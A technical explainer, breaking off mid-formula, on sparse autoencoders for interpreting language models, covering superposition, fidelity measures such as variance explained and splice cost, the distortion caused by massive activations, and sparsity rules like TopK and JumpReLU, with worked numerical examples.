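# Reconstruction Fidelity and Interpretability in Sparse Autoencoders

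## Sparse autoencoders and what is asked of them

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each activity vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned list of thousands or millions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as Arabic text or a citation in a scientific paper. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to break a trained network into parts that people can understand in order to work out how it computes its outputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) are among the early papers that applied the method to language models. Later groups scaled it to commercial models, learning as many as 34 million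 directions for a single layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers for each token at each layer. Such a vector is an activation. The layers pass information to one another through a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. For one token, a layer of a typical transformer does this twice:

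x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The numbers in the middle are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as dimensions in the residual stream.

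The individual coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it without changing the model's behaviour. MLP neurons are different. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so they are the obvious units to try to interpret.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so an observer learns little from seeing one fire on a token. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues describe one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

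One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. A network can therefore give each property its own direction if it tolerates some overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) observed this in a tiny network that had to store five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were often present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the properties in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

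Rarity matters because overlap does harm mainly when two properties occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case. Two independent properties, f₁ and f₂, are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the network stores both in the single number h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) then gives f₁ and ReLU(−h) gives f₂, where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. This readout fails only when both properties are present, because h is then zero and both look absent. It recovers 1 − p/(1 − p) of each property's variance, which is about 99% when p is 0.01. The best linear readout recovers half, however rare the properties are.

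Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. If two properties lie along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both, although the directions do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues describe another case, a network with one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive inputs, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires on just one of the inputs, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that sparse dictionaries can also recover interpretable directions where there is no superposition, so finding such directions does not confirm the superposition hypothesis.

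Neurons may also be easier to interpret than their reputation suggests. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly are about as coherent as those that most strongly activate a learned sparse feature. At weaker activations, a neuron's inputs are more mixed and noticeably less coherent than a feature's.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

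An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through an intermediate code. The usual sparse version has two steps:

z = σ(E x + b)

x̂ = D z + c

Here x is the activation, a vector of n numbers. The encoder matrix E and the offset b turn it into M scores, and the function σ (a ReLU in the simplest design) sets most of those scores to zero. The result z is the sparse code, and each of its M entries is a latent. The decoder matrix D has one column per latent. Each column is a direction in the space of activations, and together the columns form the dictionary. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus a constant offset c.

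Classic autoencoders compress their input into far fewer latents (M) than it has dimensions (n), whereas sparse autoencoders usually have more latents than dimensions. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on 8 billion activations. When there are more directions than dimensions, an activation generally has infinitely many exact decompositions, and requiring that few latents be active narrows the choice.

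Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to minimise a loss of this form, given here as Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) write it in *Jumping Ahead*, leaving out optional extra terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the squared error, summed over the differences between the activation and its reconstruction. The function S is larger for less sparse codes, and the constant λ sets the trade-off between error and sparsity. Neither term measures whether a latent is interpretable. Designs differ in their choice of S and σ, and some fix the number of active latents and omit S.

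The encoder is deliberately simple: a matrix followed by a ReLU, which is close to what an MLP layer can compute. Better algorithms exist for finding sparse decompositions, but Bricken and colleagues worried that a more elaborate one might find structure that the model itself cannot access. Their argument is plausible, but Shi and colleagues note that later proponents did not test it.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose the activation is x = (3, 1.6, 1.3) and the dictionary holds four directions of length one. For simplicity, the offsets are zero and the encoder scores each latent by the dot product of its direction with x.

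| Latent | Direction | Score | Value after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −0.52 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.8, 0, 0.6) | −1.62 | 0 |

Two latents are active, and the activation splits into their contributions and an error:

(3, 1.6, 1.3) = 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, −0.3)

The squared error is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25, about 2% of the activation's squared length of 13.25. A fifth latent with direction (0, 0.8, −0.6) and value 0.5 would remove the error, but whether it lowers the total of error and sparsity penalty depends on λ. Suppose S counts active latents. With λ at 0.3, the total is 0.25 + 0.6 = 0.85 for two active latents and 0.9 for three, so two is better. With λ at 0.2, adding the third active latent lowers the total from 0.65 to 0.6.

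### Fidelity, sparsity and interpretability

People want three properties from a sparse autoencoder and often conflate them when discussing it. Fidelity means the reconstruction matches the original activation. Sparsity means few latents are active on any one token. Interpretability means a person can understand what each latent responds to and what it does.

Fidelity matters because studying the latents can explain only the part of an activation that they reconstruct. If the cause of a model's answer lies in the part the autoencoder failed to reproduce, the latents will not reveal it. Bricken and colleagues expect a useful set of features to account for a significant portion of what the layer does, as measured by the model's loss. This measure can disagree with squared error, since a small error may lie in a direction the model relies on heavily. Shi and colleagues also distinguish preserving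 a model's behaviour from reproducing how the model arrives at it, and a replacement can do the first without the second.

Sparsity matters because a person has to read the result. Someone can inspect forty active latents on a token, but several thousand would be little easier to read than the raw vector. Sparsity might also help latents correspond to concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position*, their defence of sparse autoencoders as tools for discovery, that a large body of text touches on a vast number of concepts but any one passage contains only a few. A sparse code likewise has many latents, with only a few active at a time.

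Users ultimately want a sparse autoencoder's latents to be interpretable. Bricken and colleagues define this by two conditions. One should be able to describe when a latent is active, in terms that hold across varied text, and how it affects later layers, consistently with the first description. A latent that meets both conditions could let someone monitor a model for a particular concept, or change the model's behaviour predictably by turning the latent up or down.

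The loss measures fidelity and sparsity but not interpretability, for which sparsity is a proxy. In the example above, latent 1 might fire on French text and latent 2 on legal contracts, or latent 1 might fire on an arbitrary mixture of Korean and HTTP requests. In either case, the error would be 0.25 with two latents active. High fidelity alone doesn't guarantee interpretability either. An autoencoder could copy every neuron of an MLP layer into its own latent and reconstruct the layer perfectly, but each polysemantic neuron would be as hard to interpret as before.

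For a given training method and dictionary size, greater sparsity typically reduces fidelity, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues note, so much of the research on new designs has tried to improve the tradeoff between the two. A better tradeoff does not necessarily make individual latents easier to understand. Shi and colleagues describe a redesigned autoencoder that at many sites needed about half as many active latents as its predecessor for the same fidelity, but human raters who did not know which design they were judging found the two about equally interpretable. The redesign is still an improvement, because there are fewer active latents to read on each token.

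It helps to distinguish "latent" from "feature". A latent is a unit of the code. Calling it a feature treats it as a candidate for a concept that the model represents, which requires further evidence. Latents exist by construction, so a dictionary of 34 million latents is no evidence that the model has 34 million concepts.

### Transcoders, and three meanings of "residual"

A transcoder is a sparse model that learns to predict a component's output from its input. The component is usually an MLP layer. A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder as a sparse autoencoder, but its loss compares x̂ with MLP(x) instead of x. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) developed transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* to trace how features in one layer give rise to features in a later one, which is awkward to do through thousands of nonlinear neurons.

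Work on sparse autoencoders and transcoders uses the word "residual" in three senses. The residual stream is the transformer's running vector. The residual of a reconstruction is the part that the sparse model failed to capture, which is x − x̂ for an autoencoder and MLP(x) − x̂ for a transcoder. "Reconstruction error" is a less confusing name for it. A residual connection, or skip connection, carries a block's input around the block and adds it to the output. Transformers have one around every attention and MLP layer, which makes the residual stream a running sum. In a sparse autoencoder or transcoder, a skip connection usually applies a learned linear map to the input before adding it to the output, and this can reduce the reconstruction error.

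Suppose such a connection, a linear map beside the latents, supplied the missing (0, 0.4, −0.3) in the example above. The squared error would drop from 0.25 to zero with two latents still active, so the loss would fall. But the dictionary would be unchanged, and latents 1 and 2 would mean exactly what they meant before.

Something similar happens in real models. Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced MLP layers in Google's Gemma 3 4B with only their most active neurons, followed by a trained linear correction. Compared with transcoders, this left a much larger reconstruction error but kept the model's predictions closer to the original. Adding further terms, including a skip connection from the layer's input, reduced the reconstruction error but did not improve the predictions. The comparison is not quite even, because the linear correction's training took the model's predictions into account as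 well as the reconstruction, which may explain part of the method's advantage. Still, a better reconstruction score doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation. The features may explain more of the model, or the improvement may come from another part of the design, such as a skip connection.

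## Measuring how faithful a reconstruction is

Researchers can measure how faithful a reconstruction is by comparing it with the original activation, number by number, or by substituting it for the activation in the model and measuring how much the predictions change. The two methods often, but not always, agree on which of two similar autoencoders is better.

### Error in the activation

The simplest measure is the mean squared error (MSE), which averages the squared error over many tokens. Its size depends on the scale of the activations. If one model's activations are ten times as large as another's, an equally good reconstruction has a hundred times the MSE. Researchers therefore divide by the error of a trivial reconstruction that always outputs the mean activation, x̄. This gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

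FVU = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than always predicting the mean activation. Reconstructions worse than that score above 1. Variance explained is 1 − FVU.

Comparisons of FVU are fair only between autoencoders with similar sparsity and dictionary size. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe the extreme case of an autoencoder with infinitely many latents. It could have a direction for every possible activation and so reconstruct each one perfectly with one active latent, without finding any structure in the activations.

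### Damage to the model's predictions

To measure the effect on the model, researchers run it on some text, replace the activation at one layer with its reconstruction, and run the later layers on that reconstruction. They then measure the cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The rise in cross-entropy is the splice cost. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured it for GPT-2 with 64 active latents at a middle layer. Cross-entropy rose from 3.958 to 4.038 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), a splice cost of 0.081. This means the probability of the correct token fell by about 8% on a typical prediction.

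Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens:

KL(p ‖ q) = sum over tokens of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the original model's probability for a token and q is the probability after the splice. Suppose the original model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the spliced model gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If the first token is correct, the cross-entropy hasn't changed, but the KL divergence is 0.04 nats. The change in cross-entropy depends only on how well the model predicts the correct token, whereas KL divergence compares the probabilities of all the tokens.

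### Loss recovered and its baseline

A splice cost of 0.081 nats is hard to judge on its own, so many papers rescale it:

loss recovered = (CE_zero − CE_spliced) / (CE_zero − CE_original)

CE stands for cross-entropy, and CE_zero is its value when a vector of zeros replaces the activation. An autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100% (*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). The benchmark suite *SAEBench* (2025) defines the measure the same way, and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses it as the main check on the model's behaviour.

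Zeroing the residual stream is a weak baseline because it erases everything the earlier layers have computed. The model then performs so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If zeroing made GPT-2 guess uniformly among its 50,257 tokens, its loss would be about 10.8 nats. Using the GPT-2 figures above, the table compares this baseline with a hypothetical stronger one, a crude replacement that achieves a loss of 5 nats.

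| Reconstruction | Splice cost (nats) | Loss recovered, baseline 10.8 | Loss recovered, baseline 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 0.081 | 98.8% | 92.3% |
| Ten times as damaging | 0.81 | 88.3% | 22.7% |

With the weak baseline, a tenfold increase in damage costs about ten percentage points. With the stronger one, it costs about seventy.

Gao and colleagues prefer to convert the loss into training compute. Within a family of language models, loss falls predictably as training compute increases, so they work out how much compute an ordinary model of that family would need to match the spliced model's loss. When they spliced an autoencoder with 16 million latents into GPT-4, the loss matched that of a model with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on loss recovered.

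The compute measure makes small increases in loss look large, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, training with a tenth of the compute would raise it by only 12%. The measure also requires a fitted curve of loss against compute for the model family, which outsiders often don't have. And two models with the same loss can make different mistakes, so a spliced GPT-4 may not behave like a smaller GPT-4. Still, the 10% figure shows that a reconstruction that looked nearly perfect on the usual scale was missing a lot.

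### When one direction holds most of the variance

Variance explained also has a problem with its baseline, the total variance, because variance depends on squared distances and a few tokens with very large activations can account for most of it. In many transformers, a few tokens have enormous values, called massive activations, in a few coordinates of the residual stream. These values often occur at the first token of a text, can be almost the same whatever the text says, and attract attention from later tokens. In Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 data, tokens with very large activations were 1.4% of the total, yet about 97% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1).

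An autoencoder can do well on such data by reproducing PC1 and little else. To see how well it does elsewhere, Delisle and Tan split the reconstruction error into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it. The two parts are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to the total squared error. Dividing each by the variance in its own part of the space gives

FVU = w₁ × FVU on PC1 + (1 − w₁) × FVU outside PC1

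where w₁ is PC1's share of the variance. For GPT-2, w₁ is 0.970. The autoencoder reproduces PC1 almost perfectly and leaves about 14% of the remaining variance unexplained, so

FVU ≈ 0.970 × 0 + 0.030 × 0.14 = 0.0042

and the autoencoder explains about 99.6% of the variance. An autoencoder that reproduced PC1 and nothing else would still explain 97%.

When the error along PC1 is negligible, the FVU outside PC1 is 1/(1 − w₁) times the total FVU. Delisle and Tan found this approximation accurate to within 0.2% in all nine models they checked. The table gives their results for six of these models. Every autoencoder had four times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, with up to 64 active per token.

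| Model | PC1's share of variance | Variance explained | Unexplained outside PC1 | Splice cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.72% | 28.4% | 0.238 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.33% | 20.8% | 0.089 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

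Qwen-2.5-7B has the highest variance explained, but also the largest error outside PC1, and that error is about 890 times its total FVU. Gemma-2-9B has the lowest variance explained and the lowest splice cost of the six models. Splice costs are only roughly comparable across models, because the models differ in depth and in how well they predict the text without the splice, and each result comes from a single training run. Even so, the table gives no reason to think that 99.96% variance explained is a better result than 93.33%.

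Despite its errors outside PC1, the GPT-2 autoencoder explained more of the remaining variance than principal component analysis, which describes each activation using the directions of greatest variance. Delisle and Tan found that the autoencoder left 14% of that variance unexplained. Principal component analysis left 54% unexplained with 64 fixed components outside PC1, and 36% when they chose the best 64 separately for each token.

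They also tested dictionaries released by other groups, again dividing the FVU outside PC1 by the total FVU. A ratio near 1 means the total is a fair guide to how well the dictionary reconstructs the activation outside PC1. The median ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Llama Scope, Google's Gemma Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. It was 1.49 for Pythia, 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for Qwen Scope.

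Much of this variation comes from how each group treats very large activations. OpenAI's autoencoders centre each GPT-2 activation and scale it to length one before encoding it, which removes the differences in size. Measuring a dictionary's error on these normalised activations gives a ratio of 1.03, while converting the same dictionary's reconstructions back to the original scale gives 10.9. The choice of scale can therefore considerably change what an FVU means.

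Qwen Scope instead left extremely large activations out of training, without stating the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median size. At the early and middle layers they tested, each cutoff removed about 0.8% of tokens, and the ratios fell from between 92 and 220 to about 1.03. At layer 18, the version with 50 active latents explained 77% of the variance on all tokens, although its squared error outside PC1 was about 21 times the variance there. Excluding the large activations made the measurement more informative but lowered the variance explained to 67%, and the unexplained share outside PC1 was 34%.

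Filtering out large activations during training is a problem if the autoencoder must later handle every token. When Delisle and Tan trained a GPT-2 autoencoder this way, its error outside PC1 on ordinary tokens was 13.4%, slightly below the standard autoencoder's 13.6%. But splicing it in at every token produced a cross-entropy of 5.32, compared with 4.11 for the standard autoencoder. The model's predictions depend on its massive activations, even though these may carry little information about the text. To avoid this problem, Delisle and Tan train with PC1 removed and add it back afterwards.

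Leaving out only the first token reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97% to about 4% in GPT-2 and about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. But in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%, because other tokens also have massive activations.

The same problem arises in vision models. In DINOv2-base, which processes images as a grid of patches, PC1 holds 96.2% of the variance across patches. An autoencoder explained 98.7% of the total variance but missed 34% of the variance outside PC1. In a version of DINOv2 with registers, which are extra tokens where the network can store large values away from the image patches, PC1 holds only 4% of the variance. The autoencoder for that model explained 57% of the total and missed 44% of the variance outside PC1. Most of the gap in total variance explained arises because the model with registers lacks a dominant direction that is easy to reconstruct.

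### When activation error and behavioural damage disagree

Under controlled conditions, mean squared error (MSE) predicts quite well how much a reconstruction damages the model's output. When Gao and colleagues held the number of active latents fixed and varied only the dictionary size, both KL divergence and the increase in loss from replacing the original activations with the reconstruction followed a power law in MSE. This relationship no longer held when they changed the number of active latents after training. It also differed between designs, since at the same MSE and sparsity, autoencoders that keep only the k largest latents damaged GPT-2's predictions less than other designs did.

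He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, found another gap between the two measures. They trained autoencoders on Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B with a target of either 80 or 160 active latents. Doubling the target barely changed the variance explained but generally reduced the splice cost. The extra latents apparently captured small parts of the activation that later layers use heavily. The results are averaged over all layers and cover only two sparsity levels for each dictionary size, so they are evidence of a gap but don't show how large it usually is.

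Results also varied across the layers of Qwen3-1.7B. Reconstructions of the residual stream and of MLP outputs preserved the model's performance well in the first two layers, much less well in the next few, and better again in later layers. Variance explained stayed substantial throughout, so someone choosing a layer by that measure alone could easily pick one where the reconstruction greatly reduces the model's performance.

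Total error can rise while the spliced model's predictions improve. Delisle and Tan tried whitening, which rescales the principal directions before training to make their variances more equal and undoes the scaling afterwards. This stops the training loss from giving PC1 so much weight. In Qwen-2.5-7B, total FVU rose to 2.4 times its previous value, but error outside PC1 fell by 39% and the spliced model's cross-entropy fell from 2.505 to 2.465.

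Error outside PC1 doesn't always track damage. In GPT-2, whitening also reduced that error slightly, from 13.7% to 13.4%, yet the spliced model's cross-entropy rose from 4.114 to 4.136. Excluding PC1 removes one large distortion, but the measure still weights the remaining directions by their variance, which doesn't necessarily match their importance to the model. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that the linearly predictable part of the error and the remainder both contribute to the damage.

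### Whether linear readouts survive

Some researchers care less about the model's next token than about what they can read from its activations. A linear readout, or linear probe, is a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates that predicts some property of the input, such as whether the text is in French. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) shows that two reconstructions with the same squared error and sparsity can preserve different readouts.

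His measure fits one readout to the original activations and another to the reconstructions, then compares their predictions. The readouts use ridge regression, which is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large weights. If the rows of a matrix X are n activations and y lists a property's value for each, the fitted predictions are K_X y, where

K_X = X (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹ Xᵀ

and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The distortion for that property is the squared difference between K_X y and the predictions from the reconstructions.

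Suppose there are two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the penalty λ is 0.5. Reconstruction A changes the first to (1.5, 0) and leaves the second alone. Reconstruction B leaves the first alone and changes the second to (0, 1.5). Each has a total squared error of 0.25 and needs only one active latent per activation. Suppose also that a property is 1 for the first activation and 0 for the second. A readout of the original activations predicts 0.5 for the first, because the penalty keeps the prediction below 1. The prediction is 0.69 after reconstruction A, a distortion of 0.037, and still 0.5 after B. If the property is instead 0 for the first activation and 1 for the second, B causes this distortion and A causes none.

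Deshpande added this distortion, averaged over random targets, to the training loss. He also kept the squared error, because accurate readouts alone don't guarantee that the model's behavior is preserved. If a reconstruction rotated every activation in the same way, a refitted readout would work exactly as before, but the model's later layers would still be tuned to the original directions.

He trained three pairs of autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 small. The two in each pair differed only in whether training included the extra loss term. With the term, readout distortion on new text was 10.6–11.4% lower, and squared error was no higher. Results were appreciably better for 67–69% of the random targets he tested and appreciably worse for 9–10%.

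Preserving readouts had mixed effects on the model itself. On ordinary web text, KL divergence from the original model was 1–3% lower with the new autoencoders. But accuracy fell by 0.9–2.4 percentage points on indirect object identification, which tests whether the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. An average over web text can miss damage to a specific ability, so anyone using an autoencoder to study such an ability should also measure how much splicing in the autoencoder hurts performance on that task. In a separate test on Pythia-160M, the extra term didn't make concepts easier to detect from a few latents, although this test used only one pair of autoencoders.

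### Certifying a model through its reconstruction

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, try to turn the splice test into a statistical guarantee. They first run the autoencoder on calibration text and collect every latent that is ever among the 64 most active on an input. They then restrict the autoencoder to this pool and splice it into the model. With high probability, the original model's expected loss on new text is at most

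spliced loss + loss gap + Δ × (share of inputs that need a latent outside the pool) + sampling margin

The loss gap is the average absolute difference between the original model's loss and the spliced model's. Δ is the largest possible difference, which is finite because each prediction is mixed equally with a uniform guess. The sampling margin shrinks as the number of test sequences grows. A certificate counts as informative if it is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens.

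All three models passed. Under a stricter version of the bound, which allows for every possible pool of the same size, GPT-2 Small needed 2,000 test sequences to pass, Gemma-2B about 3,000 and Llama-3-8B about 5,000. With 5,000 sequences, the strict bound for Llama was 16.5 bits, just below the 17.0 bits of a uniform guess. The version above gave 8.2 bits for Llama, and testing the original model without an autoencoder gave 5.6 bits.

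Passing this test is weak evidence of faithfulness because a uniform guess is very easy to beat. A high loss recovered is weak evidence for much the same reason. The certificate also provides little information beyond the splice cost. If splicing nearly always makes the predictions worse, the spliced loss is roughly the original loss plus the gap, and the bound then adds the gap again. For Llama-3-8B at layer 30, the original loss is 5.29 bits and the gap is 0.92. Adding twice the gap and a small term for latents outside the pool to the original loss gives 7.17 bits, the limit that Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal report for unlimited test data.

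Their comparison of layers is more informative. At layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the spliced model's top next-token prediction matched the original's 67% of the time. The rate was 47% at layer 24, 18% at layer 16 and under 1% at layer 4. No amount of test data would produce an informative certificate at layers 4, 8, 12 or 16.

An early splice might do more damage because the reconstruction is worse, or because there are more layers left to magnify its error. To separate these explanations, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal measured how far the original and reconstructed activations diverged over the next few layers. At layers 4 and 8, the error was already noticeable and grew sharply within one or two layers. At layers 12 to 20, it started smaller but built up over more layers. From layer 24 onwards, it started small and hardly grew. Both explanations seem to apply to this model, though GPT-2 Small showed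 much less difference between layers.

Splicing at layer 16 of Llama raised the loss by 5.4 bits, but this probably has more to do with the dictionary Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal used, or with how they applied it, than with any general difficulty in reconstructing Llama's middle layers. Delisle and Tan's autoencoder at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, a closely related model, raised the loss by 0.089 nats, or about 0.13 bits. The two tests used different dictionaries and different text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also kept only the 64 largest latents of every autoencoder, whatever rule its developers had trained it with, which alone could have increased the loss.

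## How the sparsity rule and the training loss set the trade-off

### Why an L1 penalty shrinks the latents

A natural sparsity penalty adds a fixed amount λ to the loss for each active latent. Gradient descent can't minimise this penalty directly, because a small change in a latent's value almost never changes how many latents are active. Early sparse autoencoders for language models therefore used the L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the latents' values. It has a useful gradient, but it penalises active latents more the larger their values are.

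One dimension is enough to see the effect. Suppose the activation is a single positive number x, and one latent with value f reconstructs it. Training minimises

(x − f)² + λf, with f ≥ 0

The derivative with respect to f is −2(x − f) + λ, which is zero at

f = x − λ/2

If x is below λ/2, the best value is zero. Every active latent is therefore too small by λ/2, an error known as shrinkage.

If the penalty were a fixed λ whenever the latent is active, whatever its size, the loss would be lowest at either f = x, where it equals λ, or f = 0, where it equals x². The latent would stay off when x is below √λ and keep its full value otherwise. The table compares this count penalty with L1, using λ = 0.25 for the count and λ = 1 for L1 so that both switch the latent off when x is below 0.5.

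| True value x | Best f under L1 | Best f when counting active latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3 |

Weak latents lose the largest share of their value: 83% at x = 0.6, compared with 17% at x = 3.

Another flaw of L1 is that halving every latent's value and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction or L0. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing each direction's length at one. A later version of the penalty multiplies each latent's value by the length of its decoder direction, which makes the constraint unnecessary.

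The ReLU can also cause underestimation. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan et al.) explains that a latent's score is often slightly positive on tokens where its concept is absent. Lowering the latent's offset is the only way to make the ReLU output zero on those tokens, but this also lowers the score where the concept is present.

To measure shrinkage, Gao and colleagues kept the decoder and the set of active latents fixed, then searched for the latent values that would reconstruct each activation best. For L1-trained ReLU autoencoders, these values were larger on average than the encoder's. Using them closed only part of the gap between these autoencoders and a design without an L1 penalty, so rescaling the latents after training doesn't fully solve the problem. The penalty probably also leads to worse directions or a worse choice of active latents.

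### Gated autoencoders

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, separate two jobs that a ReLU encoder does at once: choosing which latents are active and setting their values. Each latent gets a gate score g and a magnitude score m:

g = w · (x − c) + b_gate

m = eʳ × w · (x − c) + b_mag

The latent's value is ReLU(m) if g is positive and zero otherwise. The scores m and g use the same encoder direction w, so the gate adds only two numbers per latent, a scale r and a second offset.

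The L1 penalty applies to the positive part of the gate scores g. It can shrink these scores, but they only decide which latents fire, and the magnitudes m are not penalized. Because an on-off gate passes no gradient back to its own parameters, the loss includes an extra term. This term measures how well a frozen copy of the decoder can reconstruct the activation using the positive gate scores as a code, which trains the gate to detect latents that help with reconstruction.

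Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that Gated autoencoders produced reconstructions of about the right length, while ordinary ReLU autoencoders produced ones that were too short and became shorter as λ rose. The Gated design's main drawback is that each training step runs the decoder twice and needs 50% more compute. To make the comparison fair, they gave the ReLU autoencoders 50% more latents, and the Gated design still had better fidelity at equal sparsity.

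### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK drops the sparsity penalty. The encoder computes all its scores, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The main loss is only the squared error, so nothing pushes the surviving values down. When Gao and colleagues repeated their test on TopK autoencoders, the best values were no larger on average than the encoder's. The researcher also chooses L0 directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it.

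Keeping only the k largest scores makes it easy for a latent to die, because one that never ranks in the top k receives no gradient and may never fire again. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a small loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. Only 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent autoencoder were dead, compared with about 65% of the 34 million in Anthropic's largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary.

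TopK autoencoders also adapt closely to the k used in training. Allowing many more active latents later raises the reconstruction error, although extra latents ought to reduce it. Adding one eighth of the loss at 4k to the loss at k during training fixes this, but slightly raises the error at k.

A harder problem is that every token gets exactly k latents, however much or little it contains. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the budget to a whole batch. For a batch of B tokens, they keep the B × k largest scores wherever they occur. Suppose k is 2 and the batch has two tokens:

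| | Scores | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 5, 4, 3, 0.5 | 5, 4 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Token B | 2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 2, 0.4 | 2 |

If the directions are perpendicular unit vectors and the scores are accurate, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped scores. With four active latents in total, this error is 9.35 for TopK and 0.51 for BatchTopK. *Priors in Time* (2025) explains that fixing the number of active latents for each token amounts to giving each token its own λ, while fixing the total for the batch amounts to using one λ for all its tokens.

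Bussmann and colleagues found that the number of active latents per token ranged from one to more than 80. Most of the tokens with very few active latents were the marker that opens each text, which carries little information.

BatchTopK makes one token's code depend on the other tokens in its batch, which is awkward at inference. Bussmann and colleagues therefore record the smallest score kept in each of many batches and use the average as a single threshold. After training, a latent fires if its score exceeds this threshold. L0 is then only approximately k, and all latents share the same threshold even though their typical scores may differ.

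### JumpReLU

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θ and learns it. If s is the latent's score, then

z = s if s > θ, and 0 otherwise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

This is the penalty that L1 stands in for, so the difficulty with gradients returns. For any one token, a tiny change in θ usually changes nothing. Rajamanoharan and colleagues get round this by working with the average loss over all tokens, which does change smoothly. Its gradient with respect to θ is

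(A − λ) × p(θ)

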